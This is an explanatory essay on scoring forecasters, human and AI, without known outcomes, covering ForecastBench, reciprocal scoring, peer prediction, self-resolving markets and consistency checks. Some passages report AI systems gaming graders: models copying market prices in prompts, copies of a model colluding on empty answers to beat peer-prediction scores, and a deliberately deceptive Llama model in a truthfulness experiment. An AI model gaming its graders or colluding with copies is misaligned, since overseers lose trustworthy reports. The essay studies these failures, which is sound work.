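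ForecastBench has also changed how it scores blank answers. Karger and colleagues originally filled them in with the crowd price on the day the forecasts were due. They conceded that some might find this too generous, but they didn't want to reward people for collecting prices from the market websites. The rule gave systems a reason to skip any question on which the market was likely to be more accurate. According to Dominus, ForecastBench now fills blanks with 50% and requires systems to answer at least 95% of the questions. Since a system could always have answered 50% itself, it no longer gains anything by leaving a blank instead of giving its honest forecast.

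### Copying the price

ForecastBench puts the market price in the prompt for many of its tests. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several language models repeated the price. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Its forecast matched the price exactly in 26 of 122 cases, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

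The effect of copying the market price depends on whether the grader scores questions against the outcome or against the price. When the score comes from the outcome, copying is an honest forecast for a model that has nothing to add to the market, but a model with better information gives up the (q − b)² advantage that its knowledge would have earned. When the score comes from the price, copying is the best strategy even for a model that knows the price is wrong, because it would lose the same (q − b)² by reporting what it believes.

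The correlation alone can't show which of these was happening. A model that sees a market price but no news may well treat the price as its best evidence under any scoring rule. If GPT-4.5 was trying to match the price on grading day, it was using prices that were typically ten days old when forecasts were due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out that looking up the current price would have worked better. They regard the copied forecasts as accurate but uninformative about the model's ability, and keep a separate ranking for models that see no prices.

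Dominus's analysis covers only resolved questions, so it concerns copying when forecasts are scored against outcomes. It includes 527 systems and human groups, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The analysis comes with code so that others can recompute it.

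This comparison uses the price from the day forecasts were due, although Dominus's summary says it uses the price the forecasters were shown. On 3,175 questions where both are known, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older price shown to forecasters had 0.0843. A system that exactly copied the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the market, and some of the 442 may have improved on the price they saw. The due-date price is still a reasonable standard for outside entrants. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that entrants receive the questions on the due date, have until midnight to answer and may use any method, which would include looking up the current price.

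Dominus also calculated that a system that only repeated the older price would score 70.9 on the public leaderboard's index for market questions. Of the 273 systems listed, 204 scored at or below that level. The institute's own models had a median of 51.5 without the price, about the same as always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. On average, the models' changes to the price made their forecasts worse, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

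Many of the leading systems make forecasts close to market prices. In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying. Half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and two independent forecasters who both consider an event nearly impossible will often give the same number. The human forecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

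### The parity dispute

The humans are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found them clearly more accurate than the best language model. By October 2025 the gap was down to 0.020 Brier points, and a straight-line projection had the best model matching them in November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with automated searches for recent news. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, a first for a named AI system. Its overall comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning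 that equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least that much about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

A test that finds no difference is weak evidence of equality when the margins of error are wide, as they are here. The institute acknowledged that the intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. No current system has answered those questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time.

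Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, responded within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 on a typical commission. These are good reasons to doubt that the benchmark measured the best that human teams can do, but they don't show that the AI systems are worse than the superforecasters who took part.

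Good Judgment's other main objection was that the institute had not examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or merely collected market prices. The company cited a *Financial Times* test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but no better. According to the system's explanation, one of its forecasts relied heavily on market-based trackers.

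Dominus's figures partly answer this objection. Pure copying earns an adjusted score of zero at best, while Cassi's system scored −0.022 on resolved market questions and the superforecasters scored −0.017. So Cassi's system did more than copy, unless it was lucky. Luck is a real possibility, because Dominus would expect about two of the 527 entries to look this good by chance, and only these two did. But other people had singled out both before the analysis, which makes chance a less convincing explanation than if they had been picked for their scores. The difference between the two scores is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. If ForecastBench does leave out open questions, a slight lean toward "yes" could also have helped a recent entry like Cassi's. Comparing the two on questions whose deadlines have all passed would remove that advantage.

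The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. At that time, the latest evidence from ForecastBench was the July announcement.

The Metaculus tournaments, which score forecasts only against outcomes, offer a newer comparison. Good Judgment's reply had cited them as contests that professionals win by a large margin, which was true until 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead over the ten best bots shrank from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a lead statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every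 bot.

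## Reciprocal scoring and peer prediction

Some questions resolve too late to pay forecasters for being right. Few people who made forecasts in 2022 about 2100 can expect to collect a prize, and if humanity died out by then, nobody would be left to pay those who predicted it. A grader who wants to reward careful work now can only compare forecasters with each other. Unlike the people in the earlier test of proxy scores, these forecasters know they are scored only against other people's answers.

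### Predicting another skilled group

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more when the squared error is smaller. A forecaster who expects the other group to research carefully has a reason to do the same, since that is the best way to guess what the other group will find.

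But people can also match each other without careful research. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because if everyone gives it, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone who does it gets the same number, only 500 million is stable.

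A subtler problem is that even forecasters who work hard can score better by misreporting their beliefs. Take the previous section's two forecasters, who each privately toss the same coin, which comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and then predict a public toss of it. A forecaster who saw heads believes the public toss has a 68% chance of heads. She expects an honest partner to report 68% with probability 0.68 and 32% otherwise, which averages 56%. If her score depends only on her partner's answer, her best report is therefore 56%. If her partner reasons the same way, her best report falls to 52%, and if both keep adjusting, they end up reporting 50% whatever they saw. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved in 2014 that, more generally, rewarding people for agreement draws out only what they all already know.

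Karger and colleagues avoid the problem in their mathematical model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information. In practice, they recommend a more realistic remedy, which is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If the other team has pooled many tosses, it knows which kind of coin was tossed, and its median will be 80% or 20%. Someone who saw one head then expects that median to be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, which is also the honest report. The other team's median is then an unbiased proxy, as described in the previous section.

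They calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This is a good reason to use the article only if whoever finds it persuades the rest, because on average only five of the 50 would find it on their own, too few to move the median.

### The two experiments

The first experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked online participants ten questions about quantities such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on 30 June. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions. One group competed for $100 prizes for forecasting the outcomes accurately, another competed for the same prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel,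 and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table shows standardized errors, where lower is better.

| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

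On the central forecast, the reciprocal group did clearly better than the lottery group and was statistically indistinguishable from the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.40). With all five percentiles of each forecast included, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03). This second result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up each percentile's squared distance from the outcome, which makes it improper. Forecasters would get the best expected score by giving the same number for every percentile, so part of the gap might come from the outcome group giving narrower ranges.

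The experiment also did not test the circular case that makes reciprocal scoring risky, in which two groups are rewarded only for matching each other. Participants predicted the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who were themselves competing to forecast outcomes accurately. The results therefore support using a trustworthy panel as a stand-in for the truth.

In the second experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate or closing universities. No outcome can settle most of these questions, because the policies were hypothetical. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. The teams thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home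 order would prevent the most deaths, over 40,000.

Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both were reading the same epidemiological models and news. The forecasts that assumed no new policies could be checked against actual deaths, and they were too low. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. Reciprocal scoring would not have penalized an error that both teams shared.

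### Extinction by 2100

The largest use of reciprocal scoring was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds during the four months of discussion, although there were prizes for persuasive arguments.

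The organizers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, explains that participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Only the second answer determined the reciprocal score. Participants therefore had no reason to shift their own forecast towards the crowd, but the reciprocal score didn't directly reward them for making that forecast accurate.

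Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the fifth of them with the best reciprocal scores. Among experts, the corresponding medians were 3% and 0.24%, though the top group included only five experts. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, the lower estimates should get more weight. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

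Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. People who assume others think as they do will get poor reciprocal scores if their views are unusual, whether or not those views are correct. This can't be the whole explanation, since the best-scoring superforecasters were well below their group's median, but it makes the reciprocal score an unreliable guide to who is right about 2100.

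### What 38 answers can tell

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change.

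These results do not test reciprocal scoring, which was used only for forecasts about later years. They could have provided indirect evidence if the forecasters who were right about 2024 had agreed about 2100, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk forecasts were all close to zero. Humanity's survival to 2030 would also do little to show which group is right. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001% and the median expert put it at 0.02%, so survival would shift the odds between those two forecasts by only one part in five thousand.

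The surprises about AI progress do bear on one step of the argument, which is whether AI able to replace human labour will arrive by 2070. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1% on the assumption that such AI arrives by 2070. Someone who doubted that assumption and has since seen AI progress faster than expected should move some way towards the higher figure. How dangerous such AI would be is a separate question, and none of the 38 answers addresses it. Some of the questions that resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence on whether such AI is coming. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

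### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring asks people to guess a group's answer. Peer prediction, an older family of methods, asks each person what they saw and uses that answer to predict what someone else will report. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published the original version in 2005.

The same coin shows how it works. Two people each toss it privately and report "heads" or "tails." The organizer, who knows how the coin was chosen, turns a report of "heads" into a 68% forecast that the other person will also report heads, and a report of "tails" into a 32% forecast. The Brier score then compares this forecast with the other person's report. If the other person is honest, someone who saw heads expects a score of 0.218 for reporting "heads" and 0.347 for reporting "tails" (lower is better). Honesty scores better because the other person's report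 takes the place of the outcome in an ordinary proper score.

"Truthful in equilibrium" means that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The guarantee does not cover cases where others are dishonest. Suppose both people always say "heads" without looking. Each then scores 0.102, while one who switched to "tails" would get a worse score of 0.462. Neither has a reason to change, so this is also an equilibrium, and it gives both people better scores than honesty does. If both instead looked but swapped the two words, that would be an equilibrium too, with exactly the same scores as honesty.

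The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organizer to know how the coin was chosen. Suppose each person in a large crowd tosses the coin once, reports the result, and predicts what share of the crowd will report heads. The first part of each person's score is the logarithm of the ratio of their answer's actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. This is positive when the answer is more common than the crowd predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

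If the coin is the 80% coin, 80% of the crowd report heads. Those who saw heads predict that 68% will report heads, and the others predict 32%, for an average prediction of 58%. Saying "heads" therefore scores ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31, while saying "tails" scores −0.62. With the other coin, "heads" scores −0.62 and "tails" scores 0.31. Someone who saw heads believes there is an 80% chance that this is the 80% coin, and so expects to score 0.13 by saying "heads" and −0.43 by saying "tails".

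If everyone says "heads" and predicts that everyone will, no answer is more common than predicted, so the answers score zero. Whether honesty scores better depends on how much weight the organizer gives the prediction part of the score. With equal weights, the honest crowd's expected penalty for imperfect predictions is also 0.13, which cancels the gain from its answers.

The organizer can also discourage the empty answer by using many similar questions and paying people for how often they match a peer on the same coin, minus how often they match on different coins. Honest reporters match 68% of the time on the same coin and 50% on different ones, so they are paid for a difference of 18 percentage points. People who always say "heads" match every time in both cases and earn nothing. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) note in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that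 there are fewer real-world tests of such methods than theorems about them, and that the tests have had mixed results.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues start from the observation that someone who has seen everybody's evidence is a good substitute for the truth. In their mechanism, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report the market ends with some fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then settles all but the last few earlier ones. A forecaster who moved the probability from q to p receives

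r ln(p/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is how much p improves on q under the log score, with r in place of the outcome. Higher is better. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, and nobody knows when reporting whether they are among them.

The flat fee is there because a late forecaster could gain by misleading the final one. Suppose the probability stands at 50%, and someone whose evidence supports 60% claims 90%. If the final forecaster believes the claim and knows nothing more, r is 90%, and the false claim earns 0.37, while an honest one would have earned 0.02. If many others with their own evidence report in between, and the final forecaster nearly knows the answer, then on average the false claim loses 0.29 and an honest one still earns 0.02.

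The theorem is that it is an equilibrium for all forecasters to report honestly and believe that the others do too, and that this equilibrium is strict if enough forecasters come in between. It assumes that all forecasters are rational and indifferent to risk, that they start with the same beliefs, and that their evidence is independent given the truth. The last condition means that once the answer is known, one person's evidence doesn't help predict another's. This holds when each person sees a different toss of the same coin, but not when two people have read the same article.

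Forecasters earn nothing by repeating the current forecast, but they can still gain by agreeing on one in advance. If everyone has settled on 99%, the first to report earns 0.64 by moving the market from 50% to 99%, and nobody gains by departing from it later. A group that reports honestly, and whose evidence supports only 80%, would earn at most 0.19 in total, excluding the flat fees.

An ordinary market that settles on its own closing price has even less to keep that price accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 survey, describes such a market as a bubble without a fundamental value. It mentions a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the researchers settled on final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had believed that outcomes would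 decide their payments, so its accuracy isn't evidence of how traders would perform if they knew that final prices would decide them.

### Correcting a noisy stand-in

Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen took a different approach in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018). They accept that the stand-in is often wrong and correct the score for its error rate. Suppose a stand-in says "yes" or "no" and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A forecaster who believes 30% expects it to say "yes" with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and that is the best report under an uncorrected score. The corrected score is

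[0.8 × S(p, z) − 0.2 × S(p, not z)] / 0.6,

where z is the stand-in's answer and S is any proper score. With the Brier score, a report of 30% gets 0.623 if the stand-in says "yes" and −0.043 if it says "no". The average is 0.21, exactly what the forecaster would expect if the real outcome decided the score. This holds in general, so a strictly proper score stays strictly proper, and honesty is best even if other forecasters lie, as long as the grader has the right error rates.

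The forecaster must also have no special knowledge of the stand-in's mistakes, and the stand-in must be better or worse than a coin flip. The hard part is learning the error rates without seeing any outcomes. Liu, Wang and Chen infer them from how the peers' answers on many questions relate to each other. In the simplest case, two peers who each err independently 20% of the time disagree on 32% of questions, and a grader who sees 32% disagreement can work back to 20%. (An error rate of 80% would fit equally well, so the grader has to assume that peers are usually right.)

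The calculation fails if the peers share mistakes. Suppose each is still wrong 20% of the time, but they disagree on only 10% of questions. The grader infers an error rate of about 5% and corrects too little, so a forecaster who believes 30% does best by reporting 37%. If the peers were exact copies, they would never disagree, and the grader would make no correction.

### Do AI models make independent mistakes?

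Independence is a poor assumption for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. On one set of benchmark questions, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

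Confidence doesn't reliably identify the shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that both companies' models were often confident in the same wrong answers. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons could be due to chance. Unrelated models would also sometimes agree on a wrong answer if a question has one tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's shared mistakes with how often other models make the same mistake on that question. The cause hardly matters for peer prediction, because a shared error misleads the grader whether the models inherited it or were each drawn to a tempting option.

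All these studies use questions with fixed answers, so their results might not apply to forecasts. But models that have read the same news and learned from much the same text share evidence, like the two people with one article. Suppose five copies of a model all rely on the same single toss of the coin, which supports an 80% belief that it is the heads coin. A final forecaster who mistook the five reports for evidence from five separate tosses would conclude 99.9%, and a self-resolving market would pay according to that number.

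Copies of a model can also coordinate without communicating. Given the information that it is matched with a copy of itself, a model can infer that always answering "heads" scores higher than answering honestly, and its copy will infer the same. Subtracting agreement on unrelated questions doesn't prevent this coordination. If both copies say "yes" whenever a question has an even number of letters, they match every time on the same question and about half the time on different ones. The difference is 50 points, compared with 18 for honest reports of the coin.

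Whether training would produce such a rule depends on how it assigns rewards. The equilibrium theorems cover training that adjusts each copy's answers only by that copy's own score. Such training doesn't push an initially honest model away from honesty, because a copy can't raise its score by changing alone. The theorems don't cover training copies on their combined score, or comparing whole versions of a model by how well each version's copies score together. In those cases all the copies change at once, and a version that always says "heads" scores best.

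### Models trained and graded by their peers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Several models answer a question, and a separate, usually much smaller model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is with and without seeing another's. The answer shown to the expert is scored by how much it raises the log probability the expert gives the other answer. Subtracting the estimate made without seeing that answer removes the reward for following a convention like counting letters, provided the expert has recognized the convention.

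Under the first theorem, honesty is an equilibrium if everyone shares the same starting beliefs, and no other equilibrium has a higher average payoff. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs and gives an approximate guarantee for large groups, provided that participants and experts are drawn independently from the same population. Copies of one model, however many there are, don't provide the diversity of independent draws.

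In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer scores, without using any correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. The peer scores came from four copies of Llama, only one of which was told to deceive, so the honest answers were in the majority.

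Small experts also did better at telling honest from deceptive answers. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't solve the question alone and has to rely on participants' answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and lowers the liar's score more.

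The results depend heavily on the choice of expert, though. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between peer scores and correct answers was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher. The results also depend on the subject. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between models' average peer scores and their accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasting world events may be more like the humanities and general knowledge than mathematics.

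The collusion test varied how many of four copies were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers scored better when two or three of the four copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a copy that switched from honesty to deception generally scored lower, even when most of the others were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone, and they call protection against collusion an open problem. The tests did not include deceivers trained to raise their peer scores together, which would be a harder case.

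*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a method that requires no training. Several models judge another model's answers and earn rewards based on their agreement, and the answering model receives their majority verdict as feedback. Models with about 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion. The paper proves that honest judging is an equilibrium and describes the reward as discouraging collusion and empty consensus. Neither property helps when the judges are honest but share a misconception, as the models in the Colombian study often seem to have done.

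Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. The same test would suit AI forecasters, since it would show whether a group's agreement comes from knowledge or from a shared mistake. But forecasters predicting events in 2100 can be tested only on short-term questions, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on those had almost no relation to what people believed about the long run.

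## Consistency checks and a model's own later forecasts

A grader can catch some bad forecasts without knowing the outcomes or having other forecasts to compare them with. If a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one number is wrong. The grader can also ask the model the same question a month later and compare its answers.

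### A profit whatever happens

Suppose a model answers four questions about two events, A and B.

| Event | Model's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46% |
| B | 30% | 35% |
| Both | 20% | 16% |
| At least one | 70% | 65% |

The chances of A and B must add up to the same total as the chances of "both" and "at least one". The model's forecasts are inconsistent because the first pair adds up to 70% and the second to 90%, even though each forecast looks reasonable alone.

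A trader could exploit this if the model had to trade at its own probabilities, with contracts that pay $1 when an event happens. The trader would buy A and B for 70 cents in total and sell "both" and "at least one" for 90 cents in total. The trader would then collect and pay out $2 if both events happen, $1 if only one does, and nothing if neither does, keeping 20 cents in every case.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by such a sure profit, but with bets based on the log score. The trader moves a probability and earns the improvement in its log score, as in the previous section's self-resolving markets, except that the real outcome determines the payment. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. In the example, this is 0.024, which the trader earns by moving the forecasts to the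 corrected values in the table.

For an event and its opposite, with forecasts p and q, the violation is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If a model forecasts 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, the violation is 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. If the forecasts are 89% and 1%, their sum also misses 100% by ten points, but the violation is 0.057 because the log score penalizes the same gap more near 0% or 100%.

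### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks of this kind and tried them on language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They started with 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all of which resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. They used GPT-4o to combine these into 500 sets of related questions for each check, and the models answered every question separately. The table shows how closely the average violation tracked the Brier score across models. A positive number means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

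| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A, times chance of B given A, equals chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A, B, both, at least one | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check in the worked example barely predicted accuracy, while the checks on conditional probabilities predicted it well. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy exists because more capable models do better at both. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those of the combined checks. With so few models, the differences between individual checks may also be partly due to chance.

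The checks work equally well on distant questions. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 sets built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028, and a grader can use them today. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used them to test an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training it to forecast. Training reduced the sure profit by 15% overall, although the model became worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. This is some evidence that learning to forecast also makes a model more consistent.

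It is more doubtful that making forecasts more consistent makes them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions, corrects the forecasts to make them consistent with each other, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

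A correction that guarantees a profit also guarantees a better total log score, but not a better score on each question. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, similarly proves that moving an inconsistent set of forecasts to the nearest consistent one improves its total Brier score whatever happens. In the example, the correction raises the forecast for A from 40% to 46%. If A doesn't happen, that forecast scores worse, and the compensating gains are on the other questions, which the program made up and nobody wanted answered.

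### Coherent and wrong

The trader can make no sure profit from a forecaster whose answers are perfectly consistent with each other, however wrong they are. Such answers correspond to some assignment of probabilities to every possible combination of outcomes. If those probabilities were true, every bet at the forecaster's prices would break even on average, so no combination of bets could make money in every case. All coherent sets of forecasts get the same perfect score, so the score is proper for a forecaster with coherent beliefs, but not strictly proper.

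Some consistent sets of forecasts take no effort to produce. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes several checks. By their definitions, it passes seven of the ten. It fails both checks on conditional probabilities because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may be one reason those checks are more informative. A forecaster can pass all ten by inventing one detailed future and answering 100% or 0% according to what happens in it.

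Dragonevskiy found both kinds of failure when using the trader's profit as a training penalty. The experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and statements of fact, such as which of two mountains is higher. In one group of runs, the model learned only from correct answers to some of the statements. In the other group, it was also penalized if its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 100%, or if it gave different probabilities for the same statement in Russian and English. The penalty almost eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations on new material. But in two of the four runs, the model fell to chance level on simple chains of reasoning. Some of the failed models put every statement near 50%, while others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but had little relation to the truth.

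In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on the same statements the trader was betting on, wherever the truth was known. Eight of ten runs then passed the stability test, and a ninth narrowly missed it. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% without the trader. The second experiment also kept the best version from each run instead of the last, which may explain part of the improvement. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four still collapsed. A forecaster trained this way would need resolved questions for the Brier penalty.

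### Why honest forecasts should not drift

A model's current forecast should also equal the average of the forecasts it might make after getting more information, weighted by how likely each is. Gögl, Xing and Yau (2026), in *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning*, give the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% before the laboratory results arrive. The results may change the estimate a lot, but the weighted average of the possible new estimates should still be 30%. If that average is 45%, the model already has reason to forecast 45%.

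A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale, which *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) takes as the gold standard for how forecasts should change. Such forecasts need not rise as often as they fall. In the earlier four-day example, with a 25% chance of the event each day, the honest forecast starts at 68%. Three times out of four, the event doesn't happen on the first day and the forecast falls to 58%. Otherwise the event happens and the forecast rises to 100%. The average of the next day's forecasts is still 68%. A grader who compared forecasts only on questions that remained open would see a fall of ten points and wrongly conclude that the first forecast was too high.

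A later forecast can therefore serve as an unbiased proxy for the outcome, provided it is honest. Peer prediction also requires the other answer to be honest, but here that answer comes from the same model.

Language models don't always meet this standard. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's opinion at one point in its reasoning predicted which way it would move next. In 51 of 54 set-ups with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, models that leaned towards "yes" or "no" tended to move further in the same direction. On forecasting questions, set-ups with more of this drift also tended to have worse Brier scores. The paper suggests using its measure as a training objective, but a model that never changes its mind would score perfectly on it.

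### Learning from the next forecast

Richard Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) turned the comparison of successive forecasts into a general learning method, temporal-difference learning. It describes a weatherman who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. He says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The ordinary approach waits until Saturday to correct both forecasts, whereas a temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days with conditions like Monday's as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

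The method starts from a simple identity. If P₁ to Pₘ are the successive forecasts and z is the outcome, the error of the first forecast is the sum of all the later changes:

z − P₁ = (P₂ − P₁) + (P₃ − P₂) + … + (z − Pₘ).

If forecasts don't drift, each change averages zero, so the learner can correct each forecast using only the change that follows it. In the simplest version, each forecast moves part of the way towards the next one:

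new Pₜ = Pₜ + α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ),

where α is a small step size, and the last forecast moves towards z. With α at 0.1, Monday's 50% becomes 52.5%. Sutton also defines a family of methods between this one and learning from outcomes alone, with a parameter λ that sets how far back each change reaches.

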